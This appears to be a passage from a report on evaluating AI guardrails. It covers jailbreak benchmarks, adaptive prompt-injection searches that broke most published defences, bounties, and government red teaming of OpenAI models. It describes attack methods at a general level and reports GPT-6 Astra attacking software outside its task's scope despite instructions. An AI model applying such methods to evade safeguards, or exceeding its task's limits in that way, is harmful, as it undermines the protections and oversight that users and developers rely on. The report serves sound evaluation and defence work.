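Later work tests guardrails that developers keep updating. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes one that learns from examples of ten attacks in turn, and reports that it adapted to new attacks without forgetting earlier ones. Because the guardrail saw examples of each attack before being tested on it, the result measures recovery after the defenders have noticed an attack, not resistance when an attack first appears.

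*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports on six updates to a guardrail, each triggered by a confirmed failure in live traffic. The six threats in its experiments were three jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not covered. With live traffic, researchers don't have to simulate how attacks spread, but a failure that nobody notices triggers no update and never enters the test. Developers of such systems also need a fixed set of earlier attacks, since rerunning them after each update is the direct way to find out which ones the guardrail no longer catches.

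### The MLCommons benchmark

Testers need an agreed list of attack types to hold one back or to say which ones a test covered. MLCommons published such a list for single-message jailbreaks in February 2026. It classifies attacks by how they get past a model's guardrails, not by the harm they aim at. It has four families, divided into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and each attack belongs under exactly one mechanism. Two testers who follow the rules should therefore classify an attack the same way, and a reader can see which mechanisms a test left out.

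Version 1.0 of the benchmark followed in October 2026. As Maple and colleagues describe it, the testers took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime or hate. They put each request to a model plainly and then again inside jailbreaks. The benchmark's main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the difference between the shares of acceptable answers:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

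The non-violating rate (NVR) is the share of responses that don't break the benchmark's safety standard. Across eight publicly downloadable models, it fell from 88.92% to 81.35%.

Results on plain requests, sent without any attack, show how much of the harm comes from the attacks. The models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime and 16.67% of those under attack, so jailbreaks account for most of the unsafe answers in that category. For sexual content, the rate was 20.31% without an attack and 17.67% with one, so the models were already answering many of these requests.

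MLCommons says on its website that none of 39 models it tested matched its ordinary safety score under attack. But in version 1.0, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the automated grader may have failed to understand their answers. They may also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, in which case they would probably refuse harmless requests in the same form. Maple and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

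The grader is a serious weakness. On a sample graded by people, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. If the grader had flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, the measured unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65% under attack. The grader's true error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown, and readers can't use the published rates to correct the results.

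MLCommons keeps its attack set secret so that developers can't tune their models to it, but the attacks aren't new. They all come from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, and the harmful requests come from a public practice set. Each attack is a single message that stays the same whatever the model does. A good score therefore supports a claim about known techniques used in a fixed way, but not about attackers who combine public techniques, as the research organisation FAR.AI does in its tests, or who tune an attack to the guardrail.

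For version 1.1, Maple and colleagues plan to draw the requests from a private set, grade a larger sample by hand and build a new grader. They also plan to add attacks, since version 1.0 includes at least one mechanism from each of the eight categories but not all seventeen mechanisms. They had to leave one category out of the version 1.0 results because of a grading problem. MLCommons intends to review the taxonomy periodically as new attacks emerge.

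These updates will keep the benchmark current, but they make it harder to compare results over time. The average gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and grader had all changed. When testers replace an attack set, they should run the old and new sets on at least one unchanged system with the same grader, so they can tell whether a better result comes from a stronger model or an easier test.

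## Attacks fitted to the defence

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks don't account for people like the bookshop's customer, who tailored her question to the filter. Testers can do systematically what she did by instinct.

### How the loop works

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores each by trying it on the defended system, selects the best, and uses the results to propose better ones. Suppose a tester at the bookshop writes ten ways of asking how a novel ends. The filter blocks seven, the assistant refuses two, and one gets a hint that the heroine leaves town. The tester then writes ten variations on the question that worked and tries again. After a few more rounds, the tester may have the whole ending.

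Testers give partial credit for failed attempts. If they learned only whether the full ending came out, all ten questions would look like equal failures and they would have to guess what to try next. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) test prompt injections that try to make an AI agent use a particular software tool with particular settings. An attempt earns 0.4 points if the agent calls the right tool and up to 0.6 more for the right settings, but counts as a success only if it scores above 0.99.

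Partial credit can also lead the search to optimise the wrong thing. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model found a way to raise its score that gave no information about the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

An attacker that learns from its failures does better than one that simply tries many times. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* compares an attacker that makes independent attempts with one that makes the same number in sequence and sees the result of each. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage was clearest when both had many attempts.

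### Choosing the method, the feedback and the effort

The candidates can come from four sources. A gradient method works much as it did against image classifiers, but changes words instead of pixels. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. A search method asks a language model to rewrite the best attempts so far. People can also write the candidates themselves.

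A tester can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can with a pixel, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable for text. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared a gradient method with a search method on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks. Against one small open model, the search succeeded 45.2% of the time and the gradient method 24.1%. Stronger models wrote better attacks for the search, while models with safety training sometimes refused to write any. A tester has to check for these refusals, which otherwise look like successes for the guardrail.

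A tester might save money by developing attacks on a small open model and replaying them against the real target. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, attacks developed this way did not carry over to GPT-5, but a search aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time. A tester who relied on the replayed attacks would have missed that weakness.

The threat model should determine what feedback the attacker gets, as it does the rest of the attacker's access. Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of also showing the attacker the defending model's written reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the defender and 150 tries per scenario, the attacker broke 27 of 100 scenarios when the reasoning was hidden and 39 when it was visible.

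Their study also shows how much the result depends on the attacker's effort. The attacker is a swarm of sixteen AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and their best attempts. Each agent gets up to 20 tries per scenario, so the swarm gets up to 320. The table shows how many scenarios out of 100 were broken when the defending model's reasoning was hidden.

| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, 320 tries |
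|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |

A developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker could truthfully report that every attack failed, yet a better attacker with about twice as many tries succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues tested the models alone, with the defences that normally surround Gemini switched off. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and a model might be less likely to follow a harmful instruction.

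The attacker did even better when it could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the stronger attacker started with no list of strategies and broke 65 scenarios, with 150 tries at each. When it could add each successful strategy to a shared list as it went, it broke 95. Real attackers also keep notes, so a test that wipes the attacker's memory after every scenario probably makes the defence look stronger than it is.

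The fair number of tries depends on the claim being tested. A claim that names an attack budget needs a test that uses the whole budget. For a claim that a defence is sound, the tester should continue until further tries stop producing new breaks. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search 800 tries per scenario, and it usually levelled off after 100 to 200. The swarm was still gaining between 150 and 320, so 34 is probably not its limit against Gemini 4 Argon. Even when a search has levelled off, a different search might still find new breaks.

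### Twelve defences, most with near-zero reported success

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied these methods to twelve published defences. They first released the study in October 2025 and later published it at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

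| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Added text reminds the model which instructions to follow | Over 95% for all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | A separate classifier screens what the model reads or writes | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
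| Secret knowledge (Data Sentinel, MELON) | A hidden check, unknown to the attacker, reveals whether the model has been hijacked | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

These defences had often looked strong because they were tested against fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a public benchmark, and the search raised the success rate to 96%. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacking model was given information about how it worked.

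An attack success rate of 90% could still be an improvement if attacks always succeed against the undefended model. The researchers therefore ran the search on undefended models too, and found that some defences helped. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. PIGuard also lowered the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that filters like PIGuard would keep their advantage if developers tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate.

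The researchers also held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the automated search and the participants attempted, the search broke 69% and the participants together broke all of them. That comparison favours the crowd, because a scenario counted as broken if any one participant succeeded, while the search ran only once on each. Only three people attempted all 29, of whom one broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is good evidence that a varied crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a typical human tester is better than the search.

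The study's results can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used each developer's own test where they could, and the tests differ. They assumed attackers with ample computing, and gave the search for attacks on filters more feedback than many real attackers would get, including the filter's confidence score. They also left out designs in which an agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted material, because attacks on most of the chosen tasks would then fail automatically. The study shows that near-zero results in the developers' own tests were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, but not that every kind of defence fails.

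### Other comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same pattern on a smaller scale in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models. The original attacks succeeded 56% of the time against one undefended agent and 9% against the other, and most of the defences lowered those rates. After they fitted the attacks to each defence, every success rate was above 50%.

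The 9% comes from ready-made attacks, whereas the later figures come from attacks that the researchers optimised with full access to the model and the defence. The difference therefore doesn't show that the defences made the second agent weaker. The study shows that such an attacker can overcome the defences, but it can't show how much protection they gave, because the researchers didn't run equally optimised attacks on the undefended agents.

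*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark that lets an attacking model change its approach over 15 rounds. The defending models kept no memory between rounds, so the attacker could not wear them down over a long conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds.

Some of that rise would have happened without any adaptation. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 14% of the time. The comparison shows that a one-try result greatly understates the risk from a persistent attacker, but it can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition. The *GPT-Red* experiment can, because both of its attackers had the same number of tries.

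Averages can also hide a serious weakness. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, the overall attack success rate was 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4. In one scenario, though, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. A company whose product resembled that scenario would choose the more vulnerable model if it went by the overall rates.

According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. With multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, from a few percent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from a few percent to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that models need protection.

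The three Amazon Nova models, by contrast, did better in conversations than against single prompts. This may be because the techniques Cisco lists for the two tests are largely different, and the models resist one set better than the other. The result would be odd if the tests differed only in how many turns the attacker had. Cisco's figures therefore don't measure the effect of adaptation alone, but they give a buyer good reason to ask for both results, even though Cisco is a vendor.

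### Whether AI agents now match human testers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers could not yet rely on automated attacks to find every weakness. Automated attackers have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI trained one of them, GPT-Red, by having it attack a range of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of *GPT-Red* describes a test on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest that GPT-Red had not trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

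A developer reported these figures for its own system, and the human figure is far below the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' contest. The two studies used different scenarios and target models. *GPT-Red* also compares average success rates, while Nasr and colleagues counted a success for the whole crowd if any participant succeeded. *GPT-Red* warns in a footnote that the result doesn't make the system universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that the system would not consider.

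Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may be close to its limit on some models. Attacks from the same contest series now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are last year's human attacks replayed against newer models, which makes them a static attack set. The low rate doesn't show how well the same people would do if they had a week to work on the new models.

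The best AI agents probably now match or beat most individual human testers at prompt injection in scenarios that someone else has set up, and they can attack hundreds of scenarios without getting tired. There is much less evidence that they can notice a weakness nobody thought to put in the test. Evaluators who can afford it should use both agents and people, and what the people add depends heavily on how evaluators recruit and pay them.

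### Signs of a weak adaptive test

Any of the following is a reason to discount a low success rate in a test described as adaptive:

- The testers ran a published attack method without changing it for this defence. Nasr and colleagues found this common in work on language models, even though the same shortcut had already misled researchers on image classifiers.
- The attack budget was small, or the testers stopped while the success rate was still rising. A report that gives only the final rate, and not how it grew with the number of tries, leaves the reader unable to tell.
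- Nobody attacked the defence's own mechanism. One detector in Zhan and colleagues' study caught 61% of the original attacks. When the researchers optimised attacks to fool the detector as well as the agent, it caught 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.
- The testers gave up after one attempt at the mechanism. The developers of a jailbreak detector called JBShield had tested it with an attack aimed at its mechanism and reported a success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, also found that simple variations failed to get past it consistently, but their later version succeeded 46.2% of the time on average.
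- The attack doesn't work on the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded on 0% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini with no defence at all, so its 0% success rate against the same model behind a filter says nothing about the filter.
- All the attacks use one technique or come from one attacking model. *AutoPI* (2026), a method for generating varied prompt injections, starts from the point that a test which leaves out a technique can overstate robustness, however well it adapts the others. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best one alone.
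- The developer trained the defence on the same attacker that now tests it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it had used GPT-Red's attacks to train the model. Its results on kinds of attack and scenarios that it kept out of training are more informative, and there the model resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

A defence's developers are often best placed to avoid these faults, since they know where it is likely to be weak. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend some time trying to break it by hand before they publish, and to make it easy for others to try. At the bookshop, the person who wrote the rule about names could probably have quickly thought of renaming the characters.

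### If every defence fails, what does a buyer learn?

One objection to adaptive testing is that an attacker with unlimited resources will eventually break any defence. If so, every product will fail a test that assumes such an attacker, and the results will not help a buyer choose between them.

The attackers in these studies had far from unlimited resources, however. When the search by Nasr and colleagues broke a defended agent, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. They accept that a defence can be secure if breaking it would take more computing than anyone has, as with good encryption, but not if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. It helps a buyer to know that a product fails after about fifty automated attempts, since plenty of real attackers could make that many.

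Some systems also resist the same attack much better than others. With the same attacker, scenarios and number of tries, Kurakin and colleagues' swarm broke 34% of scenarios for Gemini 4 Argon and 99% for Kimi K3. After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a replacement, and their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They were testing their own defence, so the result needs confirmation by someone with less reason to stop attacking early. Still, a buyer could reasonably prefer a defence with such a result to one that the first serious attack breaks.

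The objection is right that a verdict of "broken" is not enough on its own. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and they leave the search for attacks that take less effort to later work. A buyer also needs to know how much effort a break takes, which is why some evaluators report it alongside the success rate. A defence that stops only casual attackers may be worth having, as Nasr and colleagues say of filters, provided that nobody sells it as protection against determined ones.

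The bookshop has already partly addressed the problem by giving each tester 20 hours and 500 questions. If an automated search using only what customers see needs at most 50 questions to find a wording that reveals the ending of any novel, the shop should expect its claim to fail. If the search needs 5,000 questions, the claim may hold, and the shop learns roughly how much persistence its filter can withstand.

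## What human testers add: bounties, contests and government teams

The bookshop's claim relies on twenty testers with up to 20 hours each, or at most 400 hours in all. Developers of large models report much bigger totals. OpenAI spent about 5,000 hours red teaming GPT-5, released in August 2025, a spokesperson said in SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. Yet at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken the model within a day of its release.

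Those claims don't show that OpenAI wasted the 5,000 hours. Two of the groups reported getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which is far from the most dangerous thing a model could explain, and OpenAI's testers may have concentrated on more serious risks. We can't tell whether the hours were well spent without knowing what the testers did with them.

### How to read a total of hours

Four hundred hours of testing could come from 20 people who each spend 20 hours on the assistant, or from 400 people who each spend one hour. If it takes three hours to work out the filter's rule about names, nobody in the larger group will do it.

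The total also leaves out what testers learned beforehand. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the private organisations that test the company's models have developed their attack methods over many launches. An hour of their work is worth more than an hour from someone who has never attacked a model.

Extra testers add little if they all have the same ideas. Suppose each of the shop's testers has a 5% chance of thinking of the renaming trick. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

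$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 64\%$$

If twenty testers each have a 5% chance of thinking of an attack, but all learned their tricks from the same forum, so that either all of them would think of it or none would, the group's chance is still 5%. A developer should therefore report how many different approaches its testers tried, as well as how long they worked.

Testers may also spread their hours over many kinds of harm. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that expert red teaming usually covers fewer areas than automated tests and tries each scenario only once. The total hours spent testing a model can hide a weak area, since a developer may protect some areas much better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological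 misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

Testers can also do more in an hour with more access and feedback, because those who can see which layer blocked a reply, and why, need far fewer guesses.

Finally, the system may change during the test. If the shop repairs its filter after each tester has used ten hours, only 200 of the 400 hours are spent testing the version customers get. The earlier hours still help, because the testers have learned how the filter works, but the shop shouldn't report all 400 as a test of the repaired filter.

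### Bounties and contests

Bounty programmes usually pay testers only if they succeed, whereas staff earn their wages either way. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, not yet released version of its Constitutional Classifiers, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These classifiers apply a written list of principles about which content to allow, and focus on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

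Anthropic ran the programme by invitation so it could give testers timely feedback. It invited participants from an earlier bounty and took applications from others with experience of red teaming or jailbreaks.

A tester who thinks she has a 5% chance of winning $25,000 can expect $1,250 on average, or $25 an hour for 50 hours' work. If she thinks her chance is only 1%, she can expect $5 an hour and will probably do something else. A guardrail with a strong reputation may therefore attract less testing, and its clean record will partly reflect that reputation.

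The size of a bounty's prize is weak evidence of robustness unless the outcome is known. When the bounty ended, Anthropic updated its announcement to say that participants would move to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. The announcement doesn't report the number of participants, the hours they spent or whether anyone won.

Outside testers did find weaknesses in the classifiers. Davies says his team, working with Anthropic, found and reported a number of attacks and helped fix them. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A bounty that turned up no universal jailbreak would therefore have been a poor reason to think none existed.

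Contests bring in more people, usually for less money each. The prizes in Nasr and colleagues' contest averaged less than $40 per participant. Most participants had little financial reason to persist, but the crowd still beat every challenge. Contests are good for collecting varied ideas but less suited to finding out how long one model can withstand a determined expert, particularly if contestants can win more easily by attacking weaker models.

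AISI and Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, used a contest to compare models in many situations. Davies reports that more capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but the differences were small, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a more capable model is safer. He attributes the larger improvements to developers' deliberate work on guardrails, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

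Developers can reuse the winning attacks long after a contest ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 prompt injections from its contests in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The test usefully compares the two models on difficult attacks written by people, but the attack set is static.

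### Five tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol covers the company's own automated search for jailbreaks, tests by four private organisations and several rounds of testing by AISI. Two further results come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and FAR.AI's press release about its own test, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

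| Tester | What the tester had | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard graphics processor | The best universal jailbreak completed 10% of a set of cyber tasks, and none after fixes |
| Four private organisations | Over a month, with the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions | Some findings, all of which OpenAI says it dealt with before launch |
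| AISI | Several rounds, with the same information and the exact wording of the policy | Universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round |
| FAR.AI | Publicly documented techniques | No universal jailbreak |
| SecureBio | A benchmark of biology prompts | 66% of high-risk prompts refused |

AISI's result is the most serious. Some of its jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks that involved finding software weaknesses and developing ways to exploit them. They also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking, whereas some jailbreaks get past a guardrail but make the model's answers worse. According to OpenAI, AISI often developed these jailbreaks within hours.

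OpenAI replied that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and that it would keep working with the institute, including on further tests of this model. AISI expected more red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

AISI's findings are consistent with FAR.AI's. FAR.AI used known techniques, while AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and tailor its attacks to it. AISI also reported its jailbreaks before launch, and FAR.AI published its result almost three weeks after launch, so OpenAI had time to change the system in between. Together, the results suggest that the guardrails stopped attackers who combined public techniques, but that experts with inside information could get past them.

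OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make an attacker spend considerable time and effort finding one. AISI found one within hours, but it could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' decisions as they were made, which real attackers can't do. An expert without that access would probably need longer, but we can't tell from AISI's test how much longer.

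The history of GPT-5.5, the previous model, is a reason for caution about the fixes. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its guardrails, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A developer's claim to have fixed a jailbreak is weaker evidence than the original tester trying and failing to repeat it. Replaying only the original attack is also too narrow a test, since AISI was concerned that similar jailbreaks would work on Sol.

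Comparing AISI's results with OpenAI's automated search gives some idea of what expert testers add. The search used as much computing as one graphics processor could do in about 80 years. When OpenAI switched off blocking, the model completed 83.0% of the cyber tasks with the search's best universal jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. So the attack barely reduced the model's abilities, but the guardrails stopped most of its attempts. AISI's jailbreaks show that this large search missed important weaknesses. Because AISI also develops automated attacks and the card doesn't specify how it found each jailbreak, this doesn't prove that people are better than machines.

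A report that nobody found a universal jailbreak can leave out requests that the model answers without one. In SecureBio's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. OpenAI notes that SecureBio found GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the high-risk prompts it didn't refuse varied considerably in risk, so not all of them were dangerous.

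### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra looks more reassuring. Four private organisations tested the model's guardrails and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also replayed cyber jailbreaks from earlier tests, and none led to a qualifying exploit on its benchmark.

OpenAI's own search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. Its internal testers could often see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The private organisations found no jailbreaks and had less information, but they did get feedback on which stages of the guardrail had blocked an attempt. The difference in results is what one would expect if access mattered, though the teams may also have differed in skill and effort.

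The criteria also changed between the two cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI first counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples, and then ran longer tests. For Astra, OpenAI assessed how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how much it weakened the model's abilities. "None found" for Astra is therefore not directly comparable with the findings for Sol. Testers may have found minor jailbreaks that didn't meet the criteria.

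The jailbreak testing section of Astra's card describes no test by AISI, the team that broke Sol's guardrails in every round. AISI did publish results from a simulation, covered in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation measured how the model behaves when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. Because AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, the result can't show whether they would have blocked the attacks.

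A later AISI test of GPT-6.2 Astra also doesn't measure how hard a jailbreak is to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, tested without the guardrails that public versions have, broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also gave the model more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Such results make guardrails more important, because a jailbreak of a more capable model could do more harm.

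### Who pays and who may publish

A developer that chooses its own testers can choose agreeable ones, and testers who hope for more work have a reason not to upset the client. A government body such as AISI doesn't depend on developers for income, but it isn't wholly independent because it relies on their voluntary cooperation for access to models before release.

Testers' permission to publish matters as much as money. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers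 not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

METR tested the model's abilities, not its guardrails, but its note is a good example for any outside evaluator. Readers need to know the terms of a test to judge how much a favourable conclusion is worth, because otherwise they can't tell whether the tester found nothing or couldn't publish what it found.

The public account of AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI. As of 26 October 2026, AISI's blog listed no post about them. The basic finding is probably more credible coming from OpenAI, which had no commercial reason to exaggerate it. But the account is incomplete, because the card doesn't give the number of rounds, the size of AISI's team or the success rate of each jailbreak.

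Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it, and details of a guardrail can help attackers find new jailbreaks. METR also thinks it reasonable for developers to check outside reports for technical secrets.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, accept that publishing too early is dangerous but object to secrecy with no end date. Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing their findings without consent, even after a fix. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs and findings. Neither clearly lets a tester warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let testers describe their work in general terms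 after a fix or a set period. They would also let testers tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

Their model is ordinary computer security, where researchers usually gave a company a few months to repair a flaw before publishing it. A developer could object that jailbreaks are harder to repair permanently. If AISI is right that similar attacks will keep working after a fix, even a general description could help someone find one. That is a reason to leave out the method, but not to hide how many serious jailbreaks testers reported or how long the developer took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish such totals.

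Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and one of Barton-Cooper's reports went unanswered, so both have an interest in the matter. Their account of the contract terms is still easy to check because they quote the developers' rules.

### Whether outsiders can report a break

If the bookshop's customer had wanted to tell the shop about her trick but had only a "thumbs down" button, the shop might never have learned how she got the ending. It could then have truthfully advertised that nobody had reported a break.

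Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, but testers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also let anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. These reports were unpaid and required no non-disclosure agreement, and testers could publish once they and Anthropic had agreed on the timing. In May 2025, Anthropic had said it would also accept reports of certain universal jailbreaks that people found on public forums.

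Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google says it prefers reports through its products because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. When they tried Google's product forms, they found nowhere to describe a method and no promise of a response.

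In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI gave for reports about its models, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging such reports, because a written record could help someone prove negligence later. They have no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence, and an overworked safety team could also explain it.

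Researchers also take a risk by testing guardrails. Attempts to get harmful output usually break a developer's terms of use, and the legal protection that companies offer to people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Some researchers will keep quiet about what they find, and others will post it on social media, where criminals can read it at the same time as the developer.

In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an outside reporting tool. It sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the companies concerned since 1988. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

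A buyer who hears that a guardrail has no known breaks should ask how an outsider would report one, how many reports the developer received last year, and how quickly it answered them. If outsiders have no working way to report breaks, the absence of reports is almost no evidence that the guardrail is robust.

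## Reporting results as success rates and as cost to break

Suppose one of the bookshop's testers spends her 500 questions asking for the endings of the 50 listed novels, ten times each. Twenty replies give an ending away, but they concern only six novels, and on the first try she got the endings of just three. The shop can report her results in several ways:

| What the shop counts | Successes | Success rate |
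|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 of 500 | 4% |
| Novels, first attempt only | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| Novels, within ten attempts | 6 of 50 | 12% |

All three rates are correct. The shop promised that no tester would get more than five endings, so only the last row tests that claim, and it shows the claim is false. Publishing only the 4% would hide this.

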